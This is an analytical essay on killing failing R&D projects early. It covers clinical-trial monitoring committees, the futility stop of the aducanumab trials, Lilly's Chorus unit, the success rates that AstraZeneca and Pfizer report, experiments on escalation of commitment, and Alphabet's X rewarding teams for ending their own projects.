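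The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the monitoring committee's members, who include specialists in the disease and a statistician. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views on the treatment. But applying these conditions too strictly may exclude the researchers who know most about the subject.

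The committee works under a written charter that sets its meeting schedule, the data it will see, the questions it must answer and the recommendations it can make. All members should agree to the charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls.

The monitoring committee's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss matters such as recruitment and dropouts. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the groups' results. The sponsor, the steering committee, the investigators and the patients should not see that comparison, even if the groups are labeled only A and B.

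Misleading early results, like those in the comparison of ddI and ddC, could discourage patients from enrolling or from continuing to take the drug. Keeping interim results secret protects a trial from this. It also removes the temptation to make those results look better than they are, which Cornelli and Yosha found in startup finance, because the team never sees them.

FDA leaves the final decision to the sponsor rather than the committee, and Teerenstra (2025) reports the same position from European regulators. When the committee recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide. A sponsor that rejects advice to stop still knows that the results are poor, which could affect how it runs the rest of the trial. So the committee keeps the drug's supporters away from the data for most of the trial, but a company with a financial interest in the drug still makes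 the decision at the end.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the drug company Biogen began two phase III trials of it with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They enrolled 3,285 patients with early disease, according to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, judgment and daily functioning, with higher scores being worse.

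Biogen planned a futility analysis for when about half the patients had had time to finish the trials. *Amyloid-β and α-Synuclein Immunotherapy* reports that an independent group carried it out. The trials were to stop if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The calculation predicted the rest of each trial from the average effect across both. This is reasonable if the trials differ only by chance, because twice as much data gives a steadier estimate, but if they really differ, the worse trial lowers the forecast for the better one.

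Suppose two trials of equal size, each with 90% power, are halfway through, with z-scores of 1.4 and −0.6. These figures are invented, not Biogen's.

| Assumption about the second half | Better trial | Worse trial |
|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | 82% | 14% |
| Each trial's own trend | 51% | Almost 0% |
| Combined trend | 17% | Less than 1% |

Only the combined trend puts both trials below 20% and stops them.

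The real trials met the criteria, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019. In October it reversed its position. It said a larger data set, which included results collected after the futility analysis cutoff, showed that the high dose had worked in EMERGE, and it blamed the earlier forecast on a less accurate method, according to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*.

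*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients in EMERGE worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. The drug therefore slowed decline by about 22%. But the difference of 0.39 points is smaller than the smallest step a clinician can record in any one area of the scale, and people still disagree about whether patients would notice it. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

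Biogen's researchers suggested that dosing explained the split. The company had changed the protocol during the trials so that more patients could reach the highest dose. ENGAGE had started a month before EMERGE, and the two trials enrolled at different rates. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE received full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

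That gap looks too small to explain the results by itself. If the benefit rose in proportion to the share of fully dosed patients, ENGAGE should have shown about three-quarters of EMERGE's benefit, or 0.3 points, but it showed none. Chance could explain the rest, either by hiding a real benefit in ENGAGE or by exaggerating one in EMERGE. Biogen also offered the dosing explanation after seeing the results, much as the X32 team did with its brain scan.

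The futility stop made the question harder to settle because only 55% of patients completed the trials. Recruitment had ended in July 2018, so the last patients would have finished around January 2020, ten months after the stop. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues list completed enrollment and a low cost of continuing among the reasons to override a futility rule. Ten more months of infusions and scans for many patients would not have been cheap, but Biogen had already paid for much of the trials, and finishing them would have given a clearer answer.

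FDA's reviewers disagreed about the evidence. The clinical review called EMERGE's result robust and "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures, but the statistical review questioned whether EMERGE still counted as a well-controlled trial with a positive outcome. In November 2020, FDA's outside advisers voted that EMERGE on its own did not provide strong evidence that the drug worked.

In June 2021 FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through its accelerated pathway. It relied on a surrogate endpoint, the removal of amyloid, which it judged reasonably likely to help patients, and it required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever received it.

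The same year, a phase III trial of lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, found that it slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale. That makes EMERGE's result more believable, though it doesn't explain ENGAGE's. If aducanumab works, the 2019 stop was a false kill that Biogen partly reversed. Otherwise, the futility rule gave the right answer despite a doubtful assumption. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments, and said that safety and efficacy were not the reason. It also ended the confirmatory trial, which was the best remaining chance of finding out whether the drug works.

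## Did early-kill models improve drug development?

A company has already paid for much of a phase III trial by the time a futility rule can stop it. Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and Pfizer reorganized their research partly to find failures sooner, and all three have reported better results since. Their reports are hard to judge because the companies count success in different ways and none ran a controlled comparison.

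### Quick win, fast fail

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at Lilly proposed a strategy called "quick win, fast fail". Under this strategy, a company spends more on early work, where small studies can show whether a drug acts on its target and has some effect in patients. Fewer drugs then enter large trials, but a larger share of them succeed, and the company puts the savings into finding new candidates.

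Paul and colleagues estimate that a new drug costs about $1.78 billion, including failures and the cost of tying up capital for years. Their model forecasts that raising the phase II pass rate from 34% to 50% would cut this by a quarter, to $1.33 billion. A second model, in *Torching the Haystack* (2012), also forecasts lower costs, as well as a shorter expected time to market.

By a rough calculation, an early test can lower the cost per approved drug, but the saving disappears if the test stops too many drugs that would have succeeded. With Norstella's pass rates, about 47 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach phase II, 13 reach phase III and 6.7 win approval. With Sertkaya and colleagues' costs, the trials come to about $430 million per approved drug. If a company adds a $5 million test before phase II that catches half of the drugs that would fail later, the cost per approved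 drug falls by 17%, to about $360 million. But if the test also stops a quarter of the drugs that would have won approval, the cost rises to about $440 million, slightly more than without the test.

Stopping a bad drug sooner lowers the cost of development but does not make any other drug work. Even if the test makes no mistakes, 6.7 drugs in 100 still win approval, so the likelihood of approval stays the same. A rise in a company's likelihood of approval must have another cause, such as better candidates, easier diseases, fewer good drugs stopped by mistake, or bad drugs stopped before the company starts counting them.

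### Lilly's Chorus unit

Lilly had been trying the idea since 2001 with Chorus, the unit that later tested X32 and 4AB. According to Harvard Business Review, Chorus had a staff of 24, including 15 senior scientists. About 50 outside experts advised the unit, and 75 outside vendors did most of the manufacturing, toxicology and clinical work. About 80% of Chorus's spending went through this network, so it had little idle capacity to pay for when it dropped a molecule.

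For each molecule, the staff listed the attributes that would decide whether it could reach the market, such as whether it acted on its target or had serious side effects. They designed small experiments to check for them, and changed the plan weekly or even daily as data arrived. They valued an experiment by how much it would change the estimated chance of launch, in either direction. If a drug has a 20% chance, an experiment that will move that chance to 60% or 5% is worth far more than one that will move it to 22% or 19%.

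The unit encouraged "loyalty to the experiment, not to the product". Staff worked on several molecules at once, and nobody followed a molecule into later development. A Harvard Business Review article supports this separation by citing an unnamed chemicals company that first tried staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines. Its failure rate did not improve, because skillful champions always found numbers to support their projects. Productivity improved only after the company began recruiting different kinds of people for early and late work. The article gives no figures for this case.

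By the end of 2007, Chorus had taken on 19 molecules and finished work on seven of them, recommending four for full development and three for termination. It used a tenth of Lilly's early-stage budget but supplied a much larger share of the molecules due to enter late phase II trials. It did so almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process and for less than a third of the cost.

Those figures show that Chorus reached decisions cheaply, but it was too early to know whether the decisions were right. Four passes out of seven is also a high rate for a unit known for killing drugs, since the article gives an expected pass rate of only about 20% for drug candidates at this stage. Lilly may have given Chorus better molecules than average, or Chorus may have been lenient, but seven molecules are too few to tell.

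The method could also delay the launch of good drugs. Chorus could run its small trials with a version of a drug that Lilly could not make in bulk. If the drug passed, Lilly still had to develop a way to manufacture it at scale.

### When a separate early stage pays

The article's rule of thumb for other companies is that a separate early stage makes sense if 20% to 40% of projects pass it, 70% to 90% of those succeed in the market, and the early stage costs between one-fifth and one-fiftieth as much per project as the late one. For drugs, the article puts these figures at about 20%, 70% and one-tenth.

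If the late stage costs $50 million per project, taking 100 projects through it costs $5 billion. Adding an early stage that costs $5 million per project and passes 20 of them cuts the total to $1.5 billion. At the least favorable end of the rule, where the early stage costs $10 million per project and passes 40, the total is still $3 billion. An early stage saves money whenever its cost, as a fraction of the late stage's cost, is smaller than the fraction of projects it stops. The rule is much stricter than that, which leaves a margin for delays and false kills.

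If 80% of a consumer goods company's projects passed an early stage costing half as much as the late one, adding that early stage would raise the company's spending from $5 billion to $6.5 billion. Harvard Business Review warns that in such industries a separate early stage may do little more than lengthen development.

The requirement that at least 70% of survivors succeed is harder to meet. In Norstella's figures, only about half of the drugs that enter phase III win approval, and drugs entering late phase II must do worse. By the article's rule, the industry's early trials do not yet predict success well enough. A separate early stage could still save money, because late trials cost much more, but the drugs that passed it would remain risky.

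### What became of Chorus

Owens, Raddad and colleagues, writing from inside Lilly, reviewed the unit's first ten years in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015). They report that it was substantially faster and cheaper than traditional development. A small early-stage unit should do best on speed and cost, and neither measure shows how many of the drugs it stopped would have worked.

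Other companies had tried similar experiments, but only Lilly stuck with one, according to Citeline's *Flexion*. Chorus's two top executives left to found Flexion, which planned to use the same fast, cheap methods on molecules that others had shelved.

Chorus increasingly worked for companies outside Lilly. In a partnership that TVM Capital Life Science (2012) announced, it took on drugs owned by single-product companies. It was still operating in 2024, as part of Lilly's external innovation organization, with a mission to help biotech companies (Informa Connect). Lilly also offers outside companies early development through ExploR&D, which PharmaVoice traces to the Chorus experiment. ExploR&D is now one of four services in Eli Lilly's *Lilly Catalyze360*.

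PharmaVoice calls the migraine drug Emgality, approved in 2018, the program's most notable success. Lilly discovered the molecule, licensed it to the startup Arteaus Therapeutics and later took it back. Several organizations made the decisions that led to its success.

Eli Lilly kept part of the early-kill idea in its own pipeline. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly seeks to quickly advance—and if needed kill—novel drugs* describes a plan by Lilly's outgoing and incoming research heads to rush drugs with new mechanisms to proof of concept and drop those that disappointed in phase II. But by 2026 Lilly was also preparing for the next phase before the data from the current one had arrived. The company says its average time from first human dose to launch has fallen from eleven years to six.

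Chorus saved money on failures and accepted that some good drugs might be late. Lilly now does the reverse, spending money on preparations it will sometimes throw away so that successful drugs arrive sooner. If 28% of drugs pass phase II, as in Norstella's figures, a company that prepares every drug for phase III in advance wastes that work about seven times in ten. It may still make more money overall if a successful drug earns enough in the years it gains.

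### AstraZeneca's and Pfizer's results

AstraZeneca revised its research strategy in 2011, after several years of below-average productivity. Its managers were to judge each project on five points: right target, right tissue, right safety, right patients and right commercial potential. A project has the "right tissue" if the drug reaches the place where it must act, a criterion much like the first of Pfizer's three questions.

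*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018) reports that the company's success rate rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The rate covers the period from the choice of a drug candidate for development to the end of phase III, so it includes failures before human trials but not rejections by regulators.

A candidate chosen in 2012 could hardly have finished phase III by 2016, because the path from first human dose to approval takes eight to ten years. The 19% therefore presumably combines the pass rates of different drugs in different phases. Most of the drugs that finished phase III in those years must have entered human trials before the 2011 revision, so the new framework could have influenced which of them continued, but not how AstraZeneca had picked them.

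Pfizer reports an even larger change. *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic* (2022) gives its clinical success rate as 2% in 2010 and 21% by the end of 2020, compared with about 11% for the industry. Pfizer counts from the first human trial to approval. It credits a policy of looking for early evidence that a drug is working, called Signs of Clinical Activity, along with better biology and the types of drug it chose to develop.

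Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* gives the pass rates for each phase:

| Phase | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| Phase I to approval | 5% | 21% |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it, so Pfizer evidently multiplies recent pass rates instead of following one group of drugs from start to finish. That would also explain how the overall rate could rise from 9% through 2019 to 21% through 2020. Such a large rise would be hard to achieve if each drug had to be followed for eight to ten years before it counted.

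Nearly all of the improvement came in phase II. Fewer drugs also failed in phase III, which suggests that Pfizer did not raise its phase II success rate by letting weaker drugs through. This evidence is incomplete, because drugs that passed phase II in 2020 had not yet finished phase III.

Pfizer's phase I pass rate stayed at 48%. It should have fallen if Pfizer had simply moved its failures to an earlier phase of human trials, so early kills during those trials cannot explain the gain by themselves. Pfizer must also have put better or easier candidates into trials, stopped more of the bad ones before they reached humans, or been lucky.

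More recently, Pfizer's *Our R&D Engine* has claimed that the company's success rate is in the top quarter of its peer group. A company can keep that rank while its own rate falls if its peers' rates fall too.

### The 18-company comparison

For 18 large companies, Schuhmacher and colleagues counted the active ingredients in clinical trials between 2006 and 2022 and the new drugs that the FDA approved in the same years. They compared these totals instead of multiplying the success rates of individual phases. On average, a company's approvals equaled 14.3% of its ingredients. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 ingredients (13.2%), Pfizer 27 from 234 (11.5%) and Lilly 12 from 108 (11.1%).

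All three are below the 14.3% average, but not by enough to matter. That average gives every company equal weight. Dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%, and at that rate Lilly would have had 14 approvals instead of 12. The average also includes 22.8% for Amgen, the highest of the 18 companies, but Amgen's listed 13 approvals from 95 ingredients give 13.7%, which would lower the average to about 13.8%.

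These figures combine years before and after the reforms, so they don't refute the companies' claims. If half of Pfizer's drugs had a 2% chance of approval and the other half a 21% chance, its rate for the whole period would be 11.5%, which is what Schuhmacher and colleagues found. A constant rate of 11.5% would produce the same result. AstraZeneca's 13.2% likewise fits either a rate of 4% for about two-fifths of its drugs and 19% for the rest, or a rate that never changed.

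The rates also measure different things:

| Rate | Starts at | Ends at | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, 4% and 19% | Choice of a candidate | End of phase III | 2005–2010 and 2012–2016 |
| Pfizer, 2% and 21% | First human trial | Approval | Up to 2010 and up to 2020 |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues, 14.3% | First human trial | First FDA approval | 2006–2022 combined |

The method of counting can change a measured success rate as much as any reform. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) calculated a success rate in two ways from the same industry data. Multiplying the recorded pass rates of the phases gave 6.9%. Tracing each drug's path, and assuming that a drug seen in phases I and III had passed phase II even if the record was missing, gave 13.8%.

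Some of the 18 companies, including Pfizer, run many phase I trials for each phase III trial. Schuhmacher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these companies test many compounds and drop the weak ones early. The six companies with the highest ratios of phase I to phase III trials had an average likelihood of approval of 13.5%, compared with 14.3% for the five with the lowest. One would expect this if early kills save money without creating successes. But the ratio is a crude measure of early killing, because a company can also run many phase III trials because it tests one drug against many diseases.

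### Faster stops across the industry

In *The endless frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) followed more than 50,000 projects, each a drug paired with a disease. They counted a project as failed if it did not reach the next phase within four years. Failure rates were lower for phases that began in 2010–2013 than for those in 2000–2009, although the drop in phase III could have been due to chance. Failure rates in human trials were still higher than in the 1990s.

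Companies also stopped projects sooner. About 70% of the projects that started in 2000–2009 ended in the year they entered preclinical research, roughly 20% more than in the previous decade. Most of these stops came before Paul and colleagues published their proposal, so companies were already moving toward earlier stopping. Failure rates in human trials were high in the same decade, which suggests that stopping projects faster does not quickly improve the quality of those that continue.

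Pharmaceutical companies contributed to the later improvement in phase I, where their projects' failure rate fell from 62.2% to 58.9%, although chance could explain the drop. In the larger trials, their failure rate rose slightly, from 77.7% to 78.7% in phase II and from 64.3% to 66.4% in phase III. The failure rate of biotech companies' projects fell from 82.2% to 77.5% in phase II and from 78.2% to 64.1% in phase III. However, the comparison ends with phases that began in 2013, only two years after AstraZeneca's revision.

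### Other explanations for the gains

Companies tend to reform after a bad period, which is often partly bad luck. AstraZeneca started below the industry average, and *Reviving an R&D pipeline* (Dolsten, Fernando and colleagues, 2021) reports that Pfizer's productivity fell more sharply than its peers' in the early 2010s. Both companies would probably have recovered somewhat without reform. A return to normal would not take them to 19% or 21%, but companies that reform without improving have little reason to publish their results, so the published cases may not be typical.

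An industry-wide improvement is a weaker explanation, at least for Pfizer, which reported its largest gains while the rest of the industry seemed to be getting worse. Pammolli and colleagues found falling failure rates only for phases that began no later than 2013. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite two earlier studies that estimated the industry's likelihood of approval at 10.4% for 2003–2011 and 7.9% for 2011–2020. Norstella's figure for 2014–2023 is lower still.

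A company's success rate can change a lot when it changes which diseases it works on. Wong and colleagues found success rates from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines. A company that divided its projects equally between the two would have an average rate of 18.4%. Raising the share of vaccines to three-quarters would increase the average to 25.9% without any improvement in the company's research.

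Fierce Biotech points out that Pfizer had left neuroscience, a notoriously difficult field. It is unclear how much this raised Pfizer's success rate. Pammolli and colleagues found the highest failure rates in drugs for the nervous system, but Wong and colleagues put the success rate of these drugs at 15.0%, slightly above the 13.8% for all drugs. In Wong's data, dropping neuroscience would raise a company's average success rate only if its remaining projects were in more successful fields, which do not include cancer.

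A company can also raise its success rate by starting fewer projects. One that takes on 100 candidates and succeeds with 4% gets four drugs. If it takes on only its best 21 and succeeds with 19%, it still gets four. It saves a great deal of money, but patients get no more drugs than before.

Buying drugs from other companies also affects the count. Of the new drugs that major drug companies had approved between 2015 and 2021, 65% came from outside, mostly from biotech companies. A company that buys a drug after good phase II results adds a likely success to its record, while similar drugs that failed stay on other companies' records. Such purchases would raise Pfizer's phase III pass rate more than its phase II rate, so they probably explain only a small part of its gain.

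Finally, the number of approvals is small. AstraZeneca had 17 in 17 years, an average of one a year. A company with that steady average would get between two and eight approvals in about nine out of ten five-year periods, so its apparent success could quadruple from one period to the next by luck.

### A study that could separate the explanations

The best test would be a randomized trial inside a company. Lilly ran two systems side by side, so it could have assigned new candidates at random to Chorus or to its standard process. Both groups would have had a similar mix of diseases and of bought-in drugs, and the same industry conditions. Within a few years, Lilly could have compared the time and cost of reaching a decision. To count false kills, it would also have had to continue developing a random sample of the drugs stopped in each group.

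Likelihood of approval would be a much harder outcome to study. A trial would need about 580 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 19%, and Lilly had only 108 drugs in human trials over 17 years. Detecting a rise as large as AstraZeneca's, from 4% to 19%, would take only about 70 drugs in each group.

A more practical study could use public trial records. Researchers would group drugs by the year they entered human trials, follow each group to approval or failure, and compare companies that reformed with companies that did not over the same years. They would compare drugs for similar diseases and analyze bought-in drugs separately. Several years of data from before each reform would show whether the company had just had a few unusually bad years. The researchers would also report approvals and spending, so that a company could not look better just by starting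 fewer projects. Most drugs that entered trials between 2012 and 2016 should have succeeded or failed by now, so enough time has passed since the reforms to try this.

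## Why reviews fail to stop projects, and rewards for stopping

An early test saves money only if managers act on the result. This is the fourth premise of the argument for stopping early. Lilly did not act on X32's brain scan, and many companies hold gate meetings without deciding anything.

### Zombies, rubber stamps and gamed milestones

A zombie project continues, although few people believe in it, because nobody decides whether to stop it. At a rubber-stamp gate, managers do make a decision, but the project gets its money regardless. Milestone gaming means shaping the evidence so that the project passes.

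All three could happen to the battery team whose cell had to keep 98% of its capacity. If the program director leaves and no one schedules the month-18 review, the project becomes a zombie. If the reviewers see that the cell has lost 6% and the agency funds the next year anyway, the gate is a rubber stamp. If the team makes 200 cells and sends the outside laboratory the best three, it has gamed the milestone.

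The reason a review fails matters because fixing one problem can make another worse. A fixed review date gets rid of zombie projects but doesn't prevent rubber-stamp reviews. Tying the budget to the decision addresses rubber-stamping, but it gives the team more to gain from a flattering result, as with the startup founders who make their results look better than they are.

Rubber-stamp reviews seem to be common, though the evidence is mostly testimony. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), in *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, write that companies rarely delay or halt funding at an ordinary stage gate, so people have little reason to prepare for the meeting and serious problems come to light late. The three are McKinsey consultants recommending a remedy, and they give no figures.

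Project champions at a chemicals company described in Harvard Business Review defeated its strict reviews by gaming them. They did not have to falsify anything, because a project produces dozens of figures and a champion who chooses which ones to present can usually find some that look good.

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, describe how projects got through the gates at the former phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early on, the business case was so uncertain that nobody could disprove it. By the time better information was available, everyone was focused on finishing the phone and had little interest in updating the case. When someone did revise it downward, the bad news drew senior managers' attention to the project, which seems to have made them less likely to end it. Projects could get through the gates this way even if everyone involved was honest and hardworking.

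### Staw's experiment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action or put more resources into it. It overlaps with the sunk cost fallacy, but psychologists who study escalation often focus more on whether the person deciding also made the original choice.

In the classic experiment, Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), business students played an executive at a fictional company and put $10 million of research money into one of its two divisions. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students whose chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%. The tendency to give more to a division that had done badly was weaker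 among students who had not made the first choice themselves.

This does not show that the students decided badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the case materials did not give enough information to tell which division would earn more from the next dollar invested. A division in trouble may need the money more, and research often takes more than five years to pay off.

Staw's result has also been hard to repeat, so his original numbers shouldn't be given much weight. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using nearly the same materials but asking about advertising or product design. In five of the seven, students gave less to a division that had done badly than to one that had done well. The average allocations were 54% to the former and 55% to the latter. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive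 reflection*, also found no escalation, and their participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

### Managers at a simulated gate

Jeffrey Schmidt's experiment in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (1996) provides better evidence for product development. He recruited 285 executive MBA students, with an average of seven years' work experience, and took them through three reviews of a fictional car-parts project. Half chose the product, either an airbag sensor or a brake sensor, and the others took over a project that a predecessor had started. Some read that the product was revolutionary and others that it was a minor improvement. Everyone received the same forecasts, which fell further below the company's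 targets at each review.

The table gives the share who voted to continue at the first review.

| Who started the project | Revolutionary product | Minor improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The person deciding | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| A predecessor | 79.2% | 59.7% |

At the first review, only people who had inherited a dull product were noticeably more willing to stop, and even most of them continued. At the second, 43% of people with the revolutionary product continued, compared with 30% of those with the dull one, while the effect of having started the project was small enough to be due to chance. By the third review, neither factor made a reliable difference.

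Participants did respond to repeated bad news. About 77% of all participants continued at the first review, but just over a third did at the second. This bias may therefore be strongest in companies that review a project only once, early on. Schmidt also varied the past accuracy of the forecasts' source, but this had no effect on anyone's commitment, which is discouraging for companies that hope to solve the problem with better data.

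Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development-Projects Harder to Shut Down*, report that managers shown identical, poor forecasts were more optimistic about the more innovative product and more likely to let it reach the market. The study's design is very similar to that of Schmidt's dissertation, which Calantone supervised, so I would not count the two as independent evidence.

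The preference for novel products was a mistake in the experiment, because Schmidt had made stopping the right answer. Outside it, a sales forecast for a new kind of product is usually less reliable than one for a cheaper version of an old product, so a manager could reasonably give the same bad forecast less weight when the product is new. Also, because every project in the experiment should have been stopped, a manager who stopped them all without considering the evidence would have had a perfect score. Experiments of this type can therefore detect when managers wrongly continue a project, but not when they wrongly stop one.

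### When everybody believes

Schmidt's participants decided alone, in about half an hour, on a project nobody around them cared about, whereas real projects have supporters. In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003), the management scholar Isabelle Royer studied failed products at two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building-materials group Lafarge. She attributed the companies' persistence to a shared faith in success that began with a champion and spread through the organization, rather than to incompetence or inertia. People who believe in a product treat each setback as a problem to solve, and those with doubts stop voicing them.

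Royer's remedy is an "exit champion", a manager with enough standing to demand hard evidence and argue for stopping. The idea is sensible, but the two cases were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often collective belief misleads companies. Many successful products also had believers who ignored early setbacks.

Some of the reasons people give for continuing a project have more to do with protecting themselves than with believing in it. A list in strategy+business includes the fear of losing others' respect, damage to one's career, and the embarrassment of breaking a public commitment. A manager with those worries may know that the project should end.

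### Companies with only one drug

If self-interest keeps projects alive, its effect should be strongest where stopping the project means closing the company. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) tested this in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, using 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into human trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had products on the market, with early-stage companies, which had none and often had only one drug in trials. They also split the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

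| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Began phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, began phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The early-stage companies with more cash took three-quarters of their drugs into phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went further in the time allowed. Tumors shrank in about 6% of patients in early-stage companies' phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Regulators eventually approved 8.5% of the early-stage companies' drugs that moved quickly into phase II, compared with 28.6% of the mature companies' drugs that did so.

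Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of one-drug companies are reluctant to stop development because they would lose their company, or at least the value of what they know about the drug. Managers at a large company can move on to another drug. A shortage of cash limits this problem, because a company that needs new money for phase II has to persuade investors first.

Reluctance to stop cannot be the whole explanation, though. Continuing with bad drugs adds failures in phase II but doesn't remove any successes. If both kinds of company had started with equally good drugs, at least as large a share of the less selective companies' drugs should have reached phase III. But about 16 of every 100 drugs that entered trials from mature companies reached phase III, compared with two of every 100 from early-stage companies with more cash. These early-stage companies probably had worse drugs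 to begin with. Lack of money for phase III is a less likely reason, since drugs from early-stage companies with less cash reached it more often.

Having worse drugs makes the small companies' rush into phase II harder to explain, unless they could not tell from phase I how bad the drugs were. Guedj and Scharfstein considered whether small companies were choosing drugs that were less likely to succeed but would earn more if they did. They found no difference in how novel the drugs were, and the few that small companies launched sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for larger companies' drugs.

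Having an outside partner didn't make the early-stage companies more likely to stop a drug. More than 60% of their drugs had an alliance at the time of phase I, typically with a large drug company that helped pay for the trials, and these drugs moved to phase II about as often as those without one.

### Evidence on the remedies

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Giving the executives better information left most of their bias toward keeping the product in place, as did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective remedies were committing the executives in advance to a rule set for them and giving the decision to someone new.

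The result for self-written rules deserves more attention because companies that adopt kill criteria often let the project team write them. A team can write a lenient rule, or later decide that the rule doesn't apply to circumstances the team had not foreseen. ARPA-E's milestones allowed both, because they were negotiated and program directors could lower or drop them. But a rule set by outsiders can also be wrong, and any strict rule will look good in an experiment where the product really is failing.

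The evidence for bringing in new deciders is fairly consistent but modest. In Schmidt's experiment, a change of manager helped when the product was dull but hardly at all when it was exciting. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the idea in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found what they call conditional support for separating the person who starts a project from the person who reviews it. At ARPA-E, a change of program director was not visibly related to early termination. A newcomer to a company where everyone believes in a project may soon believe in it too. The monitoring committees of clinical trials avoid this by staying outside the company.

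Another popular suggestion is to hold managers accountable. Simonson and Staw compared this with other techniques in *Deescalation strategies*, but a 2021 replication that followed the original materials as closely as possible did not find the effect.

When funding ends by default, a zombie project stops if nobody acts, and its supporters have to make a case for reviving it. Gupta and colleagues want each gate to release or block the next phase's budget, so that approving a project feels like signing a large check. The nearest thing to evidence for this is that the cancer-drug companies with less cash were more selective about phase II and did better in it. The drawback is that money sometimes runs out for reasons unrelated to the project, as it does for startups when venture capital is scarce.

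Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that companies that drop projects midway tend to run more projects than others, release resources in stages, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. Running more projects probably helps by itself, because engineers can move from a dropped project to a better one. The comparison can't show which of these practices matter, or whether companies already willing to stop projects simply adopt them all.

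An amnesty is a period in which people can end their own failing projects without penalty. It should prompt managers to end zombie projects they keep going only because they fear for their careers, but it won't sway managers who still believe in their projects. I know of no test of an amnesty. Managers who expect another one next year may keep failing projects going until then.

A Harvard Business Review article mentions a semiconductor manufacturer that realized its pay system discouraged people from stopping doubtful projects early. The company began to reward fast failure backed by evidence, and its product development became more productive, but the article does not quantify the improvement.

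### Alphabet's X

The best-known attempt to reward stopping is at X, the laboratory Google set up in 2010 to work on very ambitious technology, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Astro Teller, who runs X, said in a 2016 TED talk that it had paid a bonus to every member of every team that ended its own project, including one team of more than 30 people. They also got promotions and applause from their colleagues. X asks its teams to work on the hardest part of a problem first, so a fatal flaw shows up before they have spent much.

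Of these examples, Project Foghorn had the criterion closest to a textbook kill criterion. The team wanted to extract carbon dioxide from seawater and combine it with hydrogen to make a liquid fuel. The chemistry worked, but the team also had to see a way to make the fuel within about five years for $5 per gallon of gasoline equivalent (the amount with the same energy as a gallon of gasoline). In 2016 the team concluded that it could not, and X ended the project.

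Foghorn's criterion had a number and a time limit, but nobody could measure the result directly. The team had to forecast the cost of a plant that did not exist, which left plenty of room for judgment. A team at most companies might make such a forecast too optimistic. Because ending the project at X brought a bonus, the team there could also have made it too pessimistic.

Two larger projects ended much later. Makani, which built kites that carried wind turbines, joined Google in 2013. Alphabet stopped funding it in February 2020, saying that the path to a commercial product was longer and riskier than it had hoped. Loon, which supplied internet access from high-altitude balloons, began in 2011, started a commercial service in Kenya in 2020 and closed in early 2021 because it could not get its costs low enough. Both had already left X to become separate companies within Alphabet. Both projects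 ran for years despite X's culture of stopping early, although managers had better reasons to continue them, given their technical achievements, than X32's team ever had. Loon's laser links between balloons became the basis of Taara, which uses light beams to carry data between points on the ground.

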